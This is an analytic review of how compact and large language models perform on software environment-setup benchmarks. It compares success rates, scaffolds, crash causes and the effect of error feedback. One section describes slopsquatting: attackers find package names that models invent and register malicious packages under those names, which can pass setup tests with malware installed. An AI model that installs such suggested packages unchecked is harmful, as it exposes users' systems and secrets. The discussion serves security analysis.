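The standard deviations measure how much the results vary by chance between runs, but not how they would change with other repositories. Chance matters considerably for Qwen3-8B, whose standard deviation of 1.5 is more than half its average of 2.6. On the 96 repositories held out of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.2 successes per run, or one success in five runs. Qwen3-14B averaged 1.8 and Qwen3-32B 4.8. The models rank in the same order here, but the counts are too small to make the exact ratios reliable.

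Scores for the same model can also differ between studies. Eliseeva and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write no-feedback scripts for 329 repositories and counted 15 successes. Kovrigin and colleagues used the same repositories, test and kind of prompt, and averaged 9.6 successes. New package releases or a change to the model on OpenAI's servers might explain the drop. The difference of about five repositories is larger than the one between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so ranking two small models by scores from separate studies could easily put them in the wrong order.

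### What repeated attempts add

The two smallest models were also less consistent. Qwen3-8B had 13 successes across its five runs, spread over 8 repositories, or an average of about 1.6 successes in five attempts for each of those repositories. Qwen3-14B was no more consistent. Among repositories they set up at least once, the larger models averaged about 2.8 (Qwen3-32B), 2.9 (GPT-5) and 3.3 (GPT-4o).

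Inconsistent models gain more from extra attempts. Qwen3-14B set up 17 repositories within five attempts, about as many as Qwen3-32B did in one. Repeated attempts are realistic on one's own machine, where each takes only time and electricity. A developer can run pyright after each script and stop at the first one that leaves no missing imports. Even within five attempts, though, Qwen3-8B set up only 8 repositories, fewer than GPT-4o-mini averaged in one.

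The Repo2Run results are available only for five attempts, which probably makes the smaller models look closer to the larger ones than a single attempt would. Qwen3-14B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B had 64, 67 and 71 successes, and these differences are too small to rank the three models.

### How far the comparison reaches

The comparison covers one family of compact models from 2025. Another developer's 8-billion-parameter model might do better if its training data included more shell scripts and configuration files. EnvBench excludes the repositories that a fixed script could handle, so 0.8% is not an estimate of how often Qwen3-8B would set up a typical project. Within five attempts, it set up 7.6% of the repositories in Repo2Run, which Hu and colleagues did not filter for difficulty.

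The Qwen3 models ran in non-thinking mode, so they answered without first writing out a chain of reasoning. Kovrigin and colleagues chose this mode because long reasoning needs more memory and slows training. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so part of its lead may come from reasoning rather than size.

The bigger limitation is that no model could run commands. A script written without feedback has to be right the first time, and a person working that way would also fail often. Hu and colleagues' agent, which could run commands and correct its mistakes, set up 86% of the Repo2Run repositories with GPT-4o, while the same model's no-feedback scripts reached only 16.0% in five attempts. The success rates in the table are therefore not an upper limit on what a compact model can do as an agent.

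A further result from Kovrigin and colleagues gives little support to the idea that interaction helps small models most because they have the most mistakes to correct. They tested the same six models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks such as compiling code, training a model or setting up a server. The models worked in Terminus 1, a scaffold that lets them issue commands over many turns. Within ten attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 8 tasks, Qwen3-14B 14, GPT-4o-mini 19, Qwen3-32B 23, GPT-4o 25 and GPT-5 45. Their single-run averages on EnvBench follow the same order. Qwen3-8B solved about 18% as many tasks as GPT-5, almost the same ratio as on EnvBench within five attempts. The result is only suggestive because Terminal-Bench tests much more than environment setup, but it covers models small enough for an ordinary graphics card, which most studies of setup agents leave out.

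### Why GPT-4o-mini beats GPT-4o on one benchmark

GPT-4o-mini set up 84 of the Repo2Run repositories within five attempts, and GPT-4o set up 67. On EnvBench, GPT-4o set up more, with 29 compared to 15 for GPT-4o-mini.

The difference between the tests may explain this result. GPT-4o-mini's scripts crashed less often on EnvBench than GPT-4o's but left more imports unresolved. A model that writes safe but incomplete scripts would do well on Repo2Run, where the test files need only load, and badly on EnvBench, which counts every missing import. Kovrigin and colleagues noticed the low number of crashes but left the reason for future work. Chance may also have contributed, since the difference on Repo2Run is only 17 repositories out of 420 and they don't report how much its results vary between runs.

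*EnvAgent* (2026), a study of setup for scientific software, reports a similar reversal. With OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the scaffold, GPT-4.1-mini produced an executable environment for 28 of 54 repositories and GPT-4.1 for 21, though GPT-4.1 had the higher composite score on the same attempts, 26.2% to 22.3%. With the study's own agent, GPT-4.1 produced 48 executable environments and GPT-4.1-mini 36. Attempts averaged less than a minute with Codex and about half an hour with the study's agent, so the larger model's advantage may appear only in longer attempts.

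Neither reversal says much about models that fit on a laptop, since OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1-mini.

### Compact models as agents

The best agent results for small open-weight models come from *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 334 tasks from 40 repositories in nine programming languages. In each task, the agent receives a repository, a description of a reported problem and the developers' fix, and has to build a Docker environment and write a test script. The agent succeeds if the tests fail on the original code and pass once the fix is in place. Because the score measures test writing as well as setup, it is not comparable with a score on EnvBench.

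Most of the results below come from Fu and colleagues, who used a scaffold called SWE-Builder. It divides the work among four agents and has them correct their errors when the tests fail. The score for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Alibaba's programming model, comes from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DockSmith*. They used the framework that SWE-Builder is part of, but small differences in their version could have shifted the result. The parameter counts come from the models' developers.

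| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 23.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 27.0% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 37.7% |

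DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest success rate of the ten models that Fu and colleagues tested, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (35.5%) and GPT-5-Mini (34.1%). The two compact models reached about half of DeepSeek-V3.1's rate. They are about as large as consumer hardware can run, and the table includes no model with 8 or 14 billion parameters.

Fu and colleagues conclude that model size is not decisive. That is fair for the large models, where gpt-oss-120b beat a Qwen3 model with twice as many total parameters and four times as many active ones. It is less convincing for the small models, since gpt-oss-20b came last of the ten models tested and gpt-oss-120b succeeded about one and a half times as often.

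Reasoning did not clearly help on this benchmark. Kimi-K2-thinking, a reasoning version of Kimi-K2, scored 36.5%, slightly below the ordinary version's 37.6%. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 26.7%. These models are many times larger than Qwen3-8B, so thinking mode might affect a compact model differently, but the scores are a reason not to expect a large gain.

The gap also depends on the programming language. In Go, gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 46.7% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 57.5%. In Python, the rates were 15.4% and 47.9%. Go has a single standard tool for dependencies and builds, so a model has fewer chances to make a mistake. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B reached 25.0% in Rust, more than any of the ten models in the original study. Each language has only a handful of repositories, with at most eight tasks per repository, so one repository that happens to suit a model can raise its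 score by many points.

### How much depends on the scaffold

Gpt-oss-20b almost always failed in RepoLaunch, a scaffold in which a single agent issues shell commands and has less opportunity to correct itself. Fu and colleagues found that its success rate fell from 17.2% in SWE-Builder to 3.0% in RepoLaunch (10 of 334 tasks). DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 37.7% to 11.7%, a smaller relative drop. Gpt-oss-20b did better in SWE-Builder than any of the ten models did in RepoLaunch, including the largest.

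Part of such a drop can come from a mismatch between the model and its scaffold. *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, tested gpt-oss-20b in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and counted about 25 formatting errors per task. OpenAI had trained the model on its own response format, and the scaffold expected a different one. A score from such a run hardly measures the model's ability to write code. A similar mismatch may have affected gpt-oss-20b in RepoLaunch, where it submitted an environment for only 6.3% of tasks. But Qwen3-235B-A22B did so for only 6.6%, so OpenAI's format cannot be the whole explanation.

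Chen and colleagues compared scaffolds more broadly, although neither of the models they used is compact. They ran four agents on the 112 tasks of AES-Bench with GPT-4o-mini and again with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active.

| Agent | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent | 23.2% | 43.8% |
| SWE-agent | 24.1% | 62.5% |
| RepoLaunch | 40.2% | 55.4% |
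| EnvPilot | 46.4% | 75.0% |

When GPT-4o-mini replaces DeepSeek-V3, the success rate falls by 15 percentage points in RepoLaunch and 38 in SWE-agent. SWE-agent does better than RepoLaunch with DeepSeek-V3 but worse with GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues attribute this to RepoLaunch's specialised workflow, which includes a proxy that protects the model from problems caused by newer package versions. With the proxy, a weak model has fewer conflicts to resolve.

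The best scaffold for a large model may therefore be the wrong one for a small model. But there is no simple rule for choosing one. RepoLaunch is the better of these two scaffolds for GPT-4o-mini, but it was the worse of the two that Fu and colleagues tested with gpt-oss-20b. A compact model's results in one scaffold are weak evidence of what it could do in another.

### The gap to the strongest models of 2026

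GPT-5's 7.6% on EnvBench doesn't show the limit of current systems, because the model dates from 2025 and wrote its scripts without feedback. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 94.0% success rate on Repo2Run's 420 repositories for GPT-5.4 in an agent that can return to earlier checkpoints. The same agent and model succeeded on 90.7% of SetupBench's 54 repository tasks. GPT-4o had already reached 86% on the Repo2Run repositories in Hu and colleagues' agent, so most of the gap between GPT-5's 25.2% and GPT-5.4's 94.0% comes from letting the model run commands rather than from using a newer model.

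The highest Multi-Docker-Eval score in *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is 58.4%, for GPT-5.5 in an agent that tries several ways of setting up a repository in parallel. This is more than three times the score of gpt-oss-20b, but the two studies used different conditions. When Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in SWE-Builder, it scored only 32.3%, below the 37.7% that the older DeepSeek-V3.1 scored in the same scaffold in the original study. Their setup was probably harder. If so, gpt-oss-20b would score below 17% in it, and the real gap is wider than the published scores show.

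DeployBench, where agents have to get research software to run an experiment, is harder still. Wang and colleagues tested five models in the OpenHands scaffold, none of them a compact open-weight model. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 26 of 51 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (an open-weight model) on 24, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14, Grok 4.20 on 6 and GPT-5.4-Mini on 4. GPT-5.4-Mini, the only one marketed as a small model, failed all 25 machine learning tasks. It also tended to stop too soon, with failed runs lasting 5.8 minutes on average and successful ones 10.2. Its size is undisclosed and Grok 4.20 did little better, so size is only one possible reason for its low score.

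The compact models in these comparisons all date from 2025. Newer ones, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 26B A4B, could have much higher setup rates on these benchmarks. The best evidence of this from 2026 is Qwen3.5-9B's record in Anthropic's installation experiment, but that experiment involved one known program rather than a collection of unfamiliar repositories. There is also evidence that a model with 8 billion parameters can achieve a success rate above 0.8%. After specialised training, Qwen3-8B averaged 19 successes per run on EnvBench, the same as GPT-4o.

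## Where setup attempts fail

A setup script can fail by crashing (exiting with a non-zero code) or by finishing but leaving the environment incomplete. Scripts written by compact models crash far more often than those written by large ones. When Qwen3-8B wrote scripts without feedback for the 329 Python repositories in EnvBench, an average of 294 crashed per run, compared with 131 for GPT-5. Among the scripts that finished, the models differ much less in how often the environment was left incomplete.

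### Crashes and incomplete environments

Kovrigin and colleagues counted crashes in the same five runs that produced the success rates in the previous section. Subtracting the crashes from 329 gives the number of scripts that finished, and dividing the average number of successes by that number gives their success rate. The partial score counts a crashed script as zero, so the last column applies the same correction to estimate how many of a repository's import problems a finished script removed.

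| Model | Crashed | Finished | Success among finished scripts | Import problems removed by finished scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 294 | 35 | 7% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 268 | 61 | 9% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 207 | 122 | 13% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 166 | 163 | 6% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 194 | 135 | 14% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 131 | 198 | 13% | 54% |

Much of the gap between small and large models comes from crashes. Qwen3-32B set up about six times as many repositories per run as Qwen3-8B. Its scripts finished 3.5 times as often, and those that finished succeeded 1.8 times as often. GPT-5 set up nearly ten times as many repositories as Qwen3-8B. Its scripts finished 5.7 times as often, and those that finished succeeded 1.7 times as often. The pattern was the same on the 96 repositories held out of training, where Qwen3-8B averaged 89.6 crashes, Qwen3-32B 62.6 and GPT-5 36.0.

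The 7% success rate of Qwen3-8B's finished scripts probably overstates how well the model would do if it never crashed, because the scripts that finish may come from easier repositories. Applied to all 329 repositories, that rate would give about 24 successes, nearly as many as GPT-5 had. GPT-5's finished scripts cover many more repositories, presumably including harder ones, which may be why they removed a smaller share of import problems than GPT-4o's. The table may therefore make the small models' finished scripts look better than they are. A fair comparison would use only repositories on which both models' scripts finished. The 7% is also imprecise because it is based on only 13 successes in five runs.

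A setup script can run without crashing and still fail to set up the repository, and a script that attempts little has few opportunities to crash. GPT-4o-mini crashed less often than GPT-4o but set up only half as many repositories. The fixed script by Eliseeva and colleagues crashed on only 94 of the 329 repositories, fewer than GPT-5, but set up none of the 329.

### Forty scripts examined by hand

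Kovrigin and colleagues also read 40 no-feedback scripts by GPT-4o to find out what had gone wrong. Two scripts set up their repositories, 16 crashed and 22 finished with missing imports. The table gives the number of repositories for each cause, and one repository can have several causes. The paper's percentages are harder to compare because their denominators vary. For example, the same ten repositories with undeclared packages are reported as 25% of 40 in one place and 45.5% of 22 in another.

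| Cause | Crashed | Finished with missing imports |
|---|---|---|
| The code uses packages that no configuration file lists | – | 10 |
| The script leaves out an optional group, such as test packages | – | 9 |
| The code imports packages in ways that pyright can't follow | – | 5 |
| Syntax error in the script | 4 | – |
| Version conflict that the package manager can't resolve | 3 | – |
| Command that conflicts with the container, such as installing Poetry again | 3 | – |
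| Project not installed in editable mode, which links to the source folder | – | 3 |
| Script mixes pip and Poetry | 2 | – |
| Packages installed for a copy of Python that the system doesn't use | 2 | – |
| Outdated Poetry lock file | 2 | – |
| Script overlooks a configuration file | – | 2 |
| Python's search path not set | – | 2 |
| Fault in the evaluation program | 2 | – |
| Wrong Python version | 1 | 1 |
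| Missing system package | 1 | – |
| Package that doesn't exist on PyPI | 1 | – |
| Hardware that the container lacks, such as a graphics card | 1 | – |

The most common cause of failure is undeclared packages, which a no-feedback script can hardly avoid. The model doesn't see the source code, so it has to guess at any package that appears only there. A larger model may guess better, but seeing the code would help a model of any size more. Agents can search the code for imports, so undeclared packages should be less of a problem for them.

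The next two causes of failure depend partly on how EnvBench tests a setup. Leaving out an optional dependency group counts as a failure because EnvBench checks the whole codebase. Even a perfect script might fail on the five repositories with imports that pyright can't follow.

Most of the crashes have simpler causes. A shell can check a script for syntax errors without executing it, so a scaffold could catch those four cases before running anything. The scaffold could also make it clearer that Poetry is already installed. Version conflicts are harder because resolving them means finding out which versions exist and what each one requires.

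This analysis covers GPT-4o, which is not a compact model, and may not be typical even of GPT-4o. The sample was the first 40 repositories in alphabetical order with available results. In this sample, 40% of the scripts crashed, compared with an average of 59% for GPT-4o on the full benchmark. Kovrigin and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis for Qwen3-8B, so the causes of its many additional crashes remain unclear. They found that the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote its answers in the requested format, so the crashes probably don't come from a failure to produce a usable script at all.

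### Agents that repeat failed commands

Seeing the error message when a command fails helps an agent prevent many crashes, but the agent can still respond by trying nearly the same thing again. Zhou and colleagues describe this happening with FHEMPY, a Python extension for smart-home automation. The Repo2Run agent ran `poetry install`, which failed because versions in the project's lock file conflicted. The agent repeated similar commands without working out which packages conflicted, then switched from Poetry to pip.

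Switching to pip made the problem worse because pip doesn't read Poetry's lock file. It chose its own versions, which caused a series of further dependency errors. The latest output no longer showed the original conflict, so an agent that reacts only to the most recent error would be working on problems it had created itself.

Chen and colleagues observed a similar loop with Nuxt, a framework for building websites, when their agent had no access to its memory of past fixes. The agent found that Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, was missing. It installed Node.js with apt, but got version 12.22.9, and Nuxt needs version 20. The tests then failed because of a missing module, since Nuxt's repository contains several packages that have to be built before the tests can run. The agent forced a reinstallation of the dependencies and reset the repository's files, but neither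 step builds the packages, and it kept repeating itself until it failed.

Loops of repeated attempts use up an agent's limited turns. Chen and colleagues found that when system libraries were missing or builds were complicated, agents without a memory of past fixes often spent 5 to 10 steps in such loops before failing. Their own agent had at most 50 turns.

A weaker backbone seems to make this worse in some scaffolds. In ExecutionAgent, GPT-4o-mini used an average of 643,000 tokens per repository on AES-Bench, compared with 420,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which succeeded almost twice as often. In SWE-agent, however, the two models used about the same number. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini had particular trouble with Java, C and C++ projects in their own agent, EnvPilot. These projects produce long, dense error logs, and over many rounds the model drifted from its instructions. A compact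 model might well have the same problem, but GPT-4o-mini's size is unknown, so this is only indirect evidence.

### What still goes wrong with strong models

Chen and colleagues also examined the 25 failures that remained in the best run of EnvPilot with DeepSeek-V3, in which it set up 87 of the 112 repository versions in AES-Bench. They assigned each failure to one of four groups:

- Toolchain and runtime problems caused 15 failures. The agent often chose the right tool but the wrong version, or didn't make the tool available to later commands. For uv, a Python package manager written in Rust, it used a Rust compiler that was too old. In another attempt at Nuxt, it installed the package manager pnpm but didn't reload the shell settings that tell later commands where to find it.
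- Restrictions of the container caused 4. NASA's Open MCT, a program for displaying spacecraft data, tests itself in the Chrome browser, which wouldn't start in the container without an option that turns off its sandbox.
- Native dependencies, which are libraries compiled for a particular system, caused another 4. The machine learning library scikit-learn failed because of a mismatch in the libraries it uses for linear algebra.
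- In 2 cases the agent misread the type of project. It took the source code of PHP, which is written in C, for a Go project.

The wrong language version can stop a setup attempt during installation, as in a case reported by Zhou and colleagues. ERPNext, a program for running a business, required Python 3.14, but the container came with Python 3.11. Qwen Code, with qwen3.5-plus as its backbone, used Python 3.11, and installation stopped with a syntax error because the project's code used a feature that version doesn't have. SetupX, with the same backbone, detected the requirement and installed Python 3.13 and an older release of the project that supports it. The main packages could then be imported, but pytest still hit 171 errors while collecting the tests, and the database never started.

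Zhou and colleagues classify failures on their 100 Python repositories using their own categories. The systems they compared include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which also ran with qwen3.5-plus here. The table gives their percentages, with the corresponding number of failures in brackets. A failure can belong to more than one category.

| Category | Claude Code (27 failures) | Repo2Run (55 failures) | SetupX (8 failures) |
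|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible dependency or runtime versions | 22% (6) | 2% (1) | 38% (3) |
| Missing compilers, build tools or native libraries | 19% (5) | 7% (4) | 13% (1) |
| Invalid or incomplete package installation | 37% (10) | 40% (22) | 63% (5) |
| Unsuitable method of verification | 26% (7) | 25% (14) | 25% (2) |

The last category appears to cover agents that verify their work with the wrong check, such as collecting the tests instead of running them.

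The text of the paper doesn't fully match these numbers. It puts invalid or incomplete installations at about 38% of failures for all systems, which fits Claude Code and Repo2Run but not SetupX. SetupX had only eight failures, though, so its percentages mean little. The paper also states that the four categories cover the main failures of every system, but Repo2Run's percentages add up to 74%, so at least 14 of its 55 failures fit none of the categories. Some of these may be timeouts.

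Incomplete installation is still the most common category for all three systems, and was also the most common outcome among GPT-4o's 40 scripts. In Chen and colleagues' classification, toolchain problems are the most common. The difference probably comes more from the benchmarks than from the agents, since many of the languages in AES-Bench need a compiler and its test tolerates missing optional packages. None of these classifications includes a compact model, which may fail for simpler reasons before it reaches the problems that remain for strong models.

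### Noticing an error and repairing it

*Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EnConda-Bench, which tests these two abilities separately using working repositories with known errors planted in their READMEs.

The errors fall into five main types, with a sixth category for everything else:

- a mistake in installing a dependency
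- a wrong command or wrong syntax
- a wrong path or missing file
- steps in the wrong order
- an incompatible version, such as a README that claims support for Python 3.6 when the project needs 3.8

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted two errors into each README. Kuang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini write a setup script from the altered README, and discarded the error if the script still worked. They avoided a stronger model because it might have corrected the errors without being asked. A language model and people filtered the remaining errors further. Kuang and colleagues then split and combined these errors into 4,201 READMEs with 9,471 errors in total.

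The benchmark requires an agent to name the type of each error, describe it, propose a fix and produce a script that sets up the repository. *EvoConfig* (2026), a study of another setup agent, explains that the benchmark measures the precision and recall of the error types and the accuracy of the descriptions and of the fixes. Precision is the share of reported errors that are correct, and recall is the share of actual errors that the agent reports.

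The agents that Kuang and colleagues tested had a basic ability to locate and classify errors, but often couldn't use the feedback to make a repair that worked. In the FHEMPY case, for example, the error message identified a dependency conflict, but the agent's response didn't address it. If the same holds for compact models, clearer error messages alone would help them less than messages that also suggest a fix.

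The benchmark covers only part of the task because its errors are in the README. The most common problem in GPT-4o's 40 scripts was a package that no file mentioned. Language models wrote the benchmark's errors, which may make them tidier than the mistakes people leave in documentation. But experts rated a sample of the tasks at 3.95 out of 5 for difficulty, close to the 4.08 they gave a sample from EnvBench, so the artificial errors don't seem to make the tasks unusually easy.

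### Invented package names

Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. When a script tries to install one, pip can't find it on PyPI and returns a non-zero exit code. Because pip works out the full list of packages before it installs any, one invented name in a command with twenty packages stops all of them from being installed. The script then either stops or continues with an incomplete environment.

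Only one of GPT-4o's 40 setup scripts contained a package that wasn't on PyPI. Invented names are more common when models write code from a short request. Spracklen and colleagues studied 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, invented names made up 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models, as reported in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026).

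Churilov repeated the experiment with five newer models and almost 200,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had disappeared. But DeepSeek V3.2 is far too large for consumer hardware, so the result doesn't show that compact models have caught up.

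Larger models still appear to invent packages much less often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares smaller and larger models from three families. The share of invented packages was lower in the larger models, falling from 47.9% to 27.6% for Qwen, from 38.2% to 18.4% for Gemma and from 39.2% to 20.9% for DeepSeek. The smallest Qwen model has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for Qwen3-8B, so 47.9% is not a good estimate for the compact models tested on environment setup.

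Rates from different studies are also hard to compare because they depend on how each study defines an invented package. In the comparison of the three families, treating modules from Python's standard library as invented packages would have raised the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. Another complication is that a Python package and the module it provides can have different names, as with PyYAML and its module `yaml`. Churilov found that 26 names in an earlier version of his results were correct import statements of this kind. When an import is missing, a setup agent has the same problem, because it knows the module's name but has to work out which package to install.

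These rates probably overstate the problem for environment setup, because a script that runs `pip install -r requirements.txt` takes package names from the project's own list, not from the model. The risk is greater in projects with undeclared packages, where the model has to supply the names. Wrong names can also come from documentation. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes natural inventions, which the model produces unprompted, from induced ones, where the request asks for a package that doesn't exist. A misspelled or obsolete package name in a README resembles an induced invention.

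An invented package name becomes dangerous when somebody registers it. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone asks a language model for code many times, notes which nonexistent packages it keeps suggesting, and uploads malicious packages under those names. Anyone who later follows the model's suggestion installs the attacker's code. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, its JavaScript counterpart, and neither reviews a new user's first upload. Churilov estimates that generating code on the scale of his study to find such names would cost about $1,160. All five models in his study invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several models.

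Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study. The rate was the same for names on an accidentally published list as for unpublished names. Some of the new packages may be harmless, but one contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages that PyPI or npm had removed.

Once an attacker registers a package name that a model invented, the installation command returns zero, and if the malicious package contains a module with the expected name, pyright reports no missing import. An attempt can therefore pass the EnvBench test with malware installed. Checking that the package exists before installing it doesn't catch the mistake either. Churilov points out a similar weakness in a method that trains models to avoid invented names by checking them against the package index, since a name that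 an attacker has already registered looks valid.

A setup agent is more exposed to malicious packages than a developer who reads each command before running it. The agent may install dozens of packages without anyone looking at their names, and pip can run a package's code while building it. Running the setup in a container limits the damage, but malicious code can still read anything the container holds, such as an access token for a private repository.

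## What error messages from package managers and build tools change

When two packages need incompatible versions of a third, pip stops and prints the conflict. pip's *Dependency Resolution*, a page of the package manager's documentation, works through an invented case in which someone asks for version 0.44.1 of package_coffee and version 4.3.0 of package_tea. The error message lists two constraints:

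- package_coffee 0.44.1 needs package_water 2.4.2 or later, but below 3.0.0
- package_tea 4.3.0 needs exactly package_water 2.3.1

No version of package_water meets the constraints of both package_coffee and package_tea. An agent can't easily change these constraints, because the packages' developers set them, but it can request a different version of either package. The documentation's solution is to keep the specified version of package_coffee and drop the version number from package_tea. Pip then chooses package_tea 4.4.3, which works with package_water 2.6.1, and the installation succeeds.

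The message shows the agent where the conflict is. It doesn't list the other versions of package_tea or what they need, so the agent has to look them up on PyPI, guess, or drop the version number and let pip search for a compatible version. pip's *Example error*, a draft message from research with pip's users, suggests searching for versions of one package that depend on a particular version of another. That would provide the missing information, but pip has no such search command.

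The message also doesn't show where the version number in package_tea 4.3.0 came from. If the agent made it up, dropping it does no harm. If it came from the project's requirements file, dropping it may install a later release that lacks a function the project calls. Neither the exit code nor pyright would reveal that mistake.

Sometimes the agent gets no conflict message. Pip starts with the newest version of each package and tries older ones when packages conflict. Finding a compatible set is NP-hard, according to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, so no known method is fast in every case. Pip can't predict how long its search will take, and it prints a line for every version it downloads. If the scaffold stops the command at a time limit, the agent may see only a list of downloads.

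### A bash agent compared with no-feedback scripts

The comparison by Eliseeva and colleagues gives a first measure of how much such messages help. Their Bash Agent receives the output of its commands (up to 30 turns, 5,000 characters each), while a model writing a no-feedback script receives none. The table shows how many EnvBench repositories had a final script that crashed and how many were set up correctly, out of 329 for Python and 665 for Java and Kotlin.

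| Language and backbone | Crashed, no feedback | Crashed, Bash Agent | Set up, no feedback | Set up, Bash Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, GPT-4o | 173 (52.6%) | 19 (5.8%) | 18 (5.47%) | 22 (6.69%) |
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 146 (44.4%) | 22 (6.7%) | 15 (4.56%) | 18 (5.47%) |
| Java and Kotlin, GPT-4o | 540 (81.2%) | 118 (17.7%) | 57 (8.57%) | 196 (29.47%) |
| Java and Kotlin, GPT-4o-mini | 479 (72.0%) | 151 (22.7%) | 74 (11.13%) | 178 (26.77%) |

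Crashes fell sharply in both groups of languages, but only Java and Kotlin had many more successes. With GPT-4o, 154 more Python scripts finished but only 4 more repositories passed, or about one for every 40 additional scripts that finished. For Java and Kotlin, 422 more scripts finished and 139 more repositories passed, or about one for every three. The ratios for GPT-4o-mini are almost the same.

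The small gain in Python may be chance. Kovrigin and colleagues found that the number of these repositories GPT-4o set up successfully without feedback had a standard deviation of 2 between runs, so a difference of four between two single runs is weak evidence. The gain for Java and Kotlin is far too large to be chance.

### Which errors the agent could see

The most likely reason for the difference is that a Java agent can see the errors that determine its score. It often ran Gradle and Maven, the build tools that the benchmark uses as its test. When a class is missing, the agent gets nearly the same error that would count against it in the benchmark, and can keep working until the build succeeds.

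Once `pip install` returns zero, nothing in the terminal shows a Python agent that the code imports a package that isn't installed. The agent could have run Pyright, which was installed in the container, but Eliseeva and colleagues mention only pyenv, pip, python and poetry as tools that it used heavily. The most common problem in GPT-4o's no-feedback scripts was a package that no configuration file lists, and pip doesn't report such a package as missing because it was never told to install it.

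If this explanation is right, feedback should have done little to reduce missing imports in Python, and that is what happened with GPT-4o. On the 44 repositories where every approach produced a script that finished, its scripts written without feedback left 55 missing imports on average, and the Bash Agent's left 52. The agent's scripts were also much shorter, about 10 lines compared with 57, which suggests that it often stopped once the main installation command had worked.

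GPT-4o-mini fits less well. On the same 44 repositories, its average fell from 151 missing imports to 80. As a Bash Agent on the 30 repositories that experts set up by hand, it left an average of 17 missing imports, compared with 43 for GPT-4o. Its scripts were longer and it used more tokens, so it may have tried more things before stopping. Even without pyright, some of those attempts would have shown import errors, for example when the agent ran part of the project.

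Results from other agents also support the explanation. Hu and colleagues' agent runs something close to its benchmark's test while it works, and it far outperformed no-feedback scripts by the same model. Li and colleagues report that their HerAgent set up 42 of 96 Python repositories from EnvBench in one attempt, while GPT-5's no-feedback scripts set up 9 within five attempts. That comparison is less controlled, because HerAgent can also return to earlier checkpoints, and Li and colleagues may have scored it with a test other than pyright. A direct experiment would give the Bash Agent pyright's output after each installation and change nothing else.

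### Failed commands left out of the final script

The scaffold also accounts for part of the fall in crashes, because it keeps only commands that have already returned zero. Those commands will usually work again, whether or not the agent learned anything from the ones that failed.

Seeing error messages can lead an agent to replace a crash with an incomplete environment. Suppose an agent runs `pip install -r requirements.txt`, which fails because one package won't compile. The agent then installs the other packages separately. Its final script contains only the second command, so it exits with code zero but leaves one package missing. A script written without feedback that used the first command would probably have crashed. The repository fails either way, but only the no-feedback script counts as a crash.

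The same thing can happen in Java. If every build fails, the scaffold leaves all the build commands out of the script, which still finishes. This may account for many of the 351 Java and Kotlin repositories where the script from the Bash Agent with GPT-4o finished but the project didn't compile.

The filter can't explain why Java and Kotlin gained so much more than Python, since the scaffold applied it to all three. It can raise the success rate only where the failed command was unnecessary, such as an attempt to install a tool that was already there. Running each no-feedback script line by line and deleting the commands that failed would show how much of the lower crash rate comes from the filter, but Eliseeva and colleagues don't report such a test.

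The two approaches also differ in how freely the model can explore the repository, but this doesn't seem to explain the gain. The Installamatic agent could also browse the files, but in EnvBench it ran no commands. With GPT-4o, it set up 9 of the 665 Java and Kotlin repositories, compared with 57 for the no-feedback scripts. The comparison isn't perfect, because the agent's prompts may have sent it to the wrong files.

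### Repairing a Dockerfile from its build log

Installamatic did worse in EnvBench partly because Eliseeva and colleagues had switched off its repair stage. *Beyond pip install* (Milliken, Kang and Yoo, 2024) describes the original system, which used GPT-4o-mini. The model writes a Dockerfile that installs the project and runs its tests. If no test passes, the system starts a new conversation containing only the Dockerfile and the log of the failed build. The model has to explain the error before it suggests a fix. It may search any file in the repository and can make at most two repairs.

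Milliken and colleagues ran the system ten times on each of 40 repositories. Without repair, 10.5% of the attempts succeeded. One repair raised this to 21.3% and a second to 28.8%, so nearly two thirds of the successes came after a failed build. The system allowed only two repairs, and the success rate was still rising at that limit. An attempt succeeds if one test passes, and the build log includes the test output, so the model again received the errors that determined its score.

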